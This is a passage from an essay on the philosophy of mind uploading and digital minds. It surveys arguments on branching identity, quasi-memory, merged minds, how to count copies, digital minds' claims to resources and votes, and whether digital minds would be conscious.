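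On the branching view, the cardiologist continues as both the biological woman and the upload. Its defenders have to explain how this can be true when the two are clearly different. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that there were two people all along, who shared one life until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. But then the number of people in her office today depends on whether engineers copy her next year. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's account and relies on the distinction between a type and its tokens. If the word "heart" appears twice on a page, the page contains two tokens of one type. The woman and the upload could similarly be two tokens of one person.

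| View of survival | If the scan destroys her brain | If her brain survives the scan |
|---|---|---|
| A person needs her living brain or body | She dies | She continues only in her body |
| A person continues as whoever is most closely related to her | She continues as the upload | She continues only in her body |
| Relation R is what matters (Parfit) | What matters continues in the upload | What matters continues in both |
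| Branching | She continues as the upload | She continues as both |

On any of these views, the biological cardiologist gains no new ability from a nondestructive scan, because copying adds skilled minds to the world without improving the ones already there. Before the scan, she can look forward to life as an upload if she believes in branching. But the woman who gets up from the scanner still reads at the same speed and still grows old.

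An upload would also start with only human abilities and might need a very different design to match an AI system. Chalmers thinks a person could survive such a redesign, provided engineers changed one part at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But many small changes could produce a mind with almost none of the cardiologist's memories or aims. On Parfit's view, little of what matters in her survival might then remain.

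### Remembering what someone else did

Sharing memories might improve existing minds without replacing them. In 1970 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the idea of quasi-memory, which makes sense of remembering another person's experience from the inside. Someone has a quasi-memory of an experience if:

1. they seem to remember having it,
2. somebody did have it, and
3. that experience caused the apparent memory in the right way.

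An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory in which the person who remembers is also the person who had the experience. Shoemaker used the idea to answer an old objection that memory can't explain personal identity, because I can only remember an experience that was already mine. Quasi-memory doesn't require the experience to have been mine. In Parfit's example, Jane receives copies of some of Paul's memory traces. She then seems to remember looking across the water in Venice at a white church against a dark cloud, although she has never been there. Because she knows the traces came from Paul, she can treat this as knowledge of what he saw.

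Marya Schechtman objected in 1990 that a memory's meaning depends on the rest of the person's mind. Suppose the cardiologist remembers a scan that made her dread a phone call, because she had promised the patient's daughter good news. If a trainee receives only this memory, he may see a gray image and feel a dread he can't explain. To remember it as she does, he also needs to know the daughter, the promise and what the image implies. That knowledge depends on other memories, so a faithful transfer may have to include much of her mind, including beliefs that are false of him, such as that he made the promise.

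The objection is weaker for memories that draw on what almost everyone knows. Most people can recognize a church and a cloud, so Jane loses little. The objection is stronger for expertise, because the features of a scan that stand out to the cardiologist may mean nothing to a beginner. Quasi-memories might therefore be most useful between people with similar knowledge. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people could leave their memories in public collections for others to absorb, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far knowledge can be separated from the desires of the person who had it.

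### Whether joined minds are one subject

Sotala and Valpola imagine Albert and Bob merging into "Albob", who remembers both lives. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, both men may continue as Albob. But some philosophers add that a survivor can be continuous with only one earlier person. In that case, Albob may be a new person, and Albert and Bob may be gone. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, think that a sudden merger would be a kind of death because it would disrupt so many direct links of memory and intention, but that both people might survive a gradual one.

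The best argument that joined minds could be one subject is that an ordinary brain already combines two halves. Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy who had the connection between his brain's halves surgically cut. When researchers asked each half about his future, the right half chose racing cars and the left half chose drafting. If cutting a connection can divide a mind, adding a similar one between two brains might unite two minds. However, later tests found more unity in such patients than this account predicts, which weakens the comparison.

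Two bodies usually have different things to do, which is a reason to expect two subjects. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that a person is unified for practical reasons, because one body has to settle on one plan. If one linked doctor is operating in Boston while the other is driving in Denver, they need two plans and two centers of attention. Even if both bodies reported a single shared experience, there might be a second subject that could not report anything.

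The question may not have a yes-or-no answer. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes rational unity (shared beliefs, goals and plans) from phenomenological unity (shared experience). Both come in degrees. A good surgical team has a lot of rational unity but little phenomenological unity, while the Hogan twins, if their family is right, share sensations but not all of their preferences. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could give several streams of attention access to one set of memories. That would be enough to share the cardiologist's knowledge without anyone becoming the same subject as her.

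### For and against a society of linked minds

Danaher and Petersen defend a more extreme possibility, in which people merge so fully that the group matters morally and its former members don't. They present this as one desirable future among several. Their first argument is that moral views have changed so much, on slavery for example, that we should be open to the idea that today's individualism is also mistaken. They then give four reasons why merging might be good:

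- People value intimacy, and a direct link would remove the last barrier to it.
- Hard problems increasingly need large teams, and some scientific papers contain more than any one of their authors understands.
- People who no longer saw themselves as separate might stop favoring themselves.
- A group can pursue goals larger than any one life and outlive its founders.

One objection is that nobody can meaningfully consent to joining minds, because the person who consents won't exist afterward. Danaher and Petersen reply that if a partial merger leaves people separate enough to object, it should also leave them free to withdraw. They say a complete merger is more like assisted suicide, and that people who think someone can rationally choose assisted suicide should accept the choice to merge too. They recommend trying moderate links first. Another objection is that communist states sacrificed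 individuals for the group. They answer that those states used coercion and weren't trying to create a single mind.

They say less about privacy. They imagine implants that send encrypted messages and let users choose who may contact them. These protections would keep outsiders from listening but wouldn't hide anything from the other members of a complete merger. Sotala and Valpola point out that people also know other people's secrets. The cardiologist might be happy to share her own memories, but her patients haven't agreed to let her colleagues relive their appointments. Zohny and Savulescu also warn that one partner could dominate the other psychologically.

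Linking could also damage independent judgment, which weakens the argument about hard problems. Suppose 100 equally accurate doctors estimate the thickness of a heart wall, and a link between them raises the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.5. By the formula for copies that share errors, their average was as good as that of nine independent doctors before and is now as good as that of two:

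100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2.0

The link would have to make each doctor much more accurate to compensate. The doctors could instead write down their estimates before connecting, but people who had merged completely would have no separate estimates.

Competition might make merging common even if most people preferred to stay separate. Sotala and Valpola argue that uploads who don't mind losing their identity could merge more easily, earn more and so pay for more copies. If such uploads started as 1% of the population and their numbers grew 10% faster each year than everyone else's, they would be the majority after 49 years, even if nobody was forced to merge.

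### How to count copies

If copies have interests of their own, people will have to decide how much weight to give a thousand of them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that running the same conscious program twice produces "twice as much" experience as running it once. By that count, a thousand identical copies of the cardiologist in pain for an hour would add up to a thousand hours of pain, while someone who counted only distinct experiences would count one hour. The two methods give similar answers once the copies are doing different things, so the dispute is mostly about exact duplicates.

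*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy counts as a new person or as another instance of the original. The law might not need to settle this. Bostrom and Shulman note that we already hold people responsible for what they did years ago, although they have changed since, and that closely related copies might similarly share rights, responsibilities and a reputation.

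### Claims to money and votes

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have very large claims on everyone else, because they could be numerous and need few resources. In their example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gets more out of every resource than anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds also raise this problem for people who aren't utilitarians but believe in equal benefits, equal votes and the freedom to have children.

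Take a country of 10 million people that pays each of them $10,000 a year, or $100 billion in total. If a billion digital citizens become entitled to equal shares, everyone gets:

$100 billion ÷ 1.01 billion ≈ $99

A digital mind might be able to live on that, but a human couldn't.

Elections would have the same problem. If an upload and its copies kept copying themselves, 24 doublings would produce about 16.8 million uploads, enough to outvote the rest of the country. If each doubling took a little over an hour, this would take little more than a day. This is impossible for now because all the world's top AI chips could run only about 2,000 uploads, so the argument applies to a future in which running a mind takes far less computing power.

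Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. This would remove the incentive to make copies to win elections, but it would become harder to defend as the copies' lives diverged. Identical twins get a vote each, and two copies who had lived apart for 20 years might reasonably ask for the same.

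Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, that share would be worth 100 times everything humans have today. The arrangement would be hard to maintain when humans are a tiny minority. One option is to create mostly digital minds that want to uphold it, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that designing minds to consent raises its own ethical problem.

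### Whether digital minds would be conscious

Many of these claims depend on whether digital minds can have experiences. Chalmers returns to gradual uploading to argue that they can. As devices replace Dave's neurons, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. It would be very odd if replacing one neuron made it vanish. If it faded, Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that his vision was normal, because his behavior would stay the same. Chalmers finds it most plausible that Dave's consciousness remains. Philosophers who think consciousness requires biology can reply that someone could be wrong about their own experience in this way, or that no device could fully replace a neuron.

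In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one, a 50% chance that this will happen by 2050, and a 20% chance that it will happen by 2030. Experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also gave the experts no rule for counting digital minds, because they couldn't find a suitable one.

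The practical advantage of copying doesn't depend on whether the copy is conscious. An AI model copied to a second computer gives the same diagnoses regardless, and a hospital could use an unconscious upload of a cardiologist in the same way. Consciousness matters far more to someone deciding whether to upload. If it requires biology, a society could upload all its members and match AI systems at every task, but nobody would be left to benefit.
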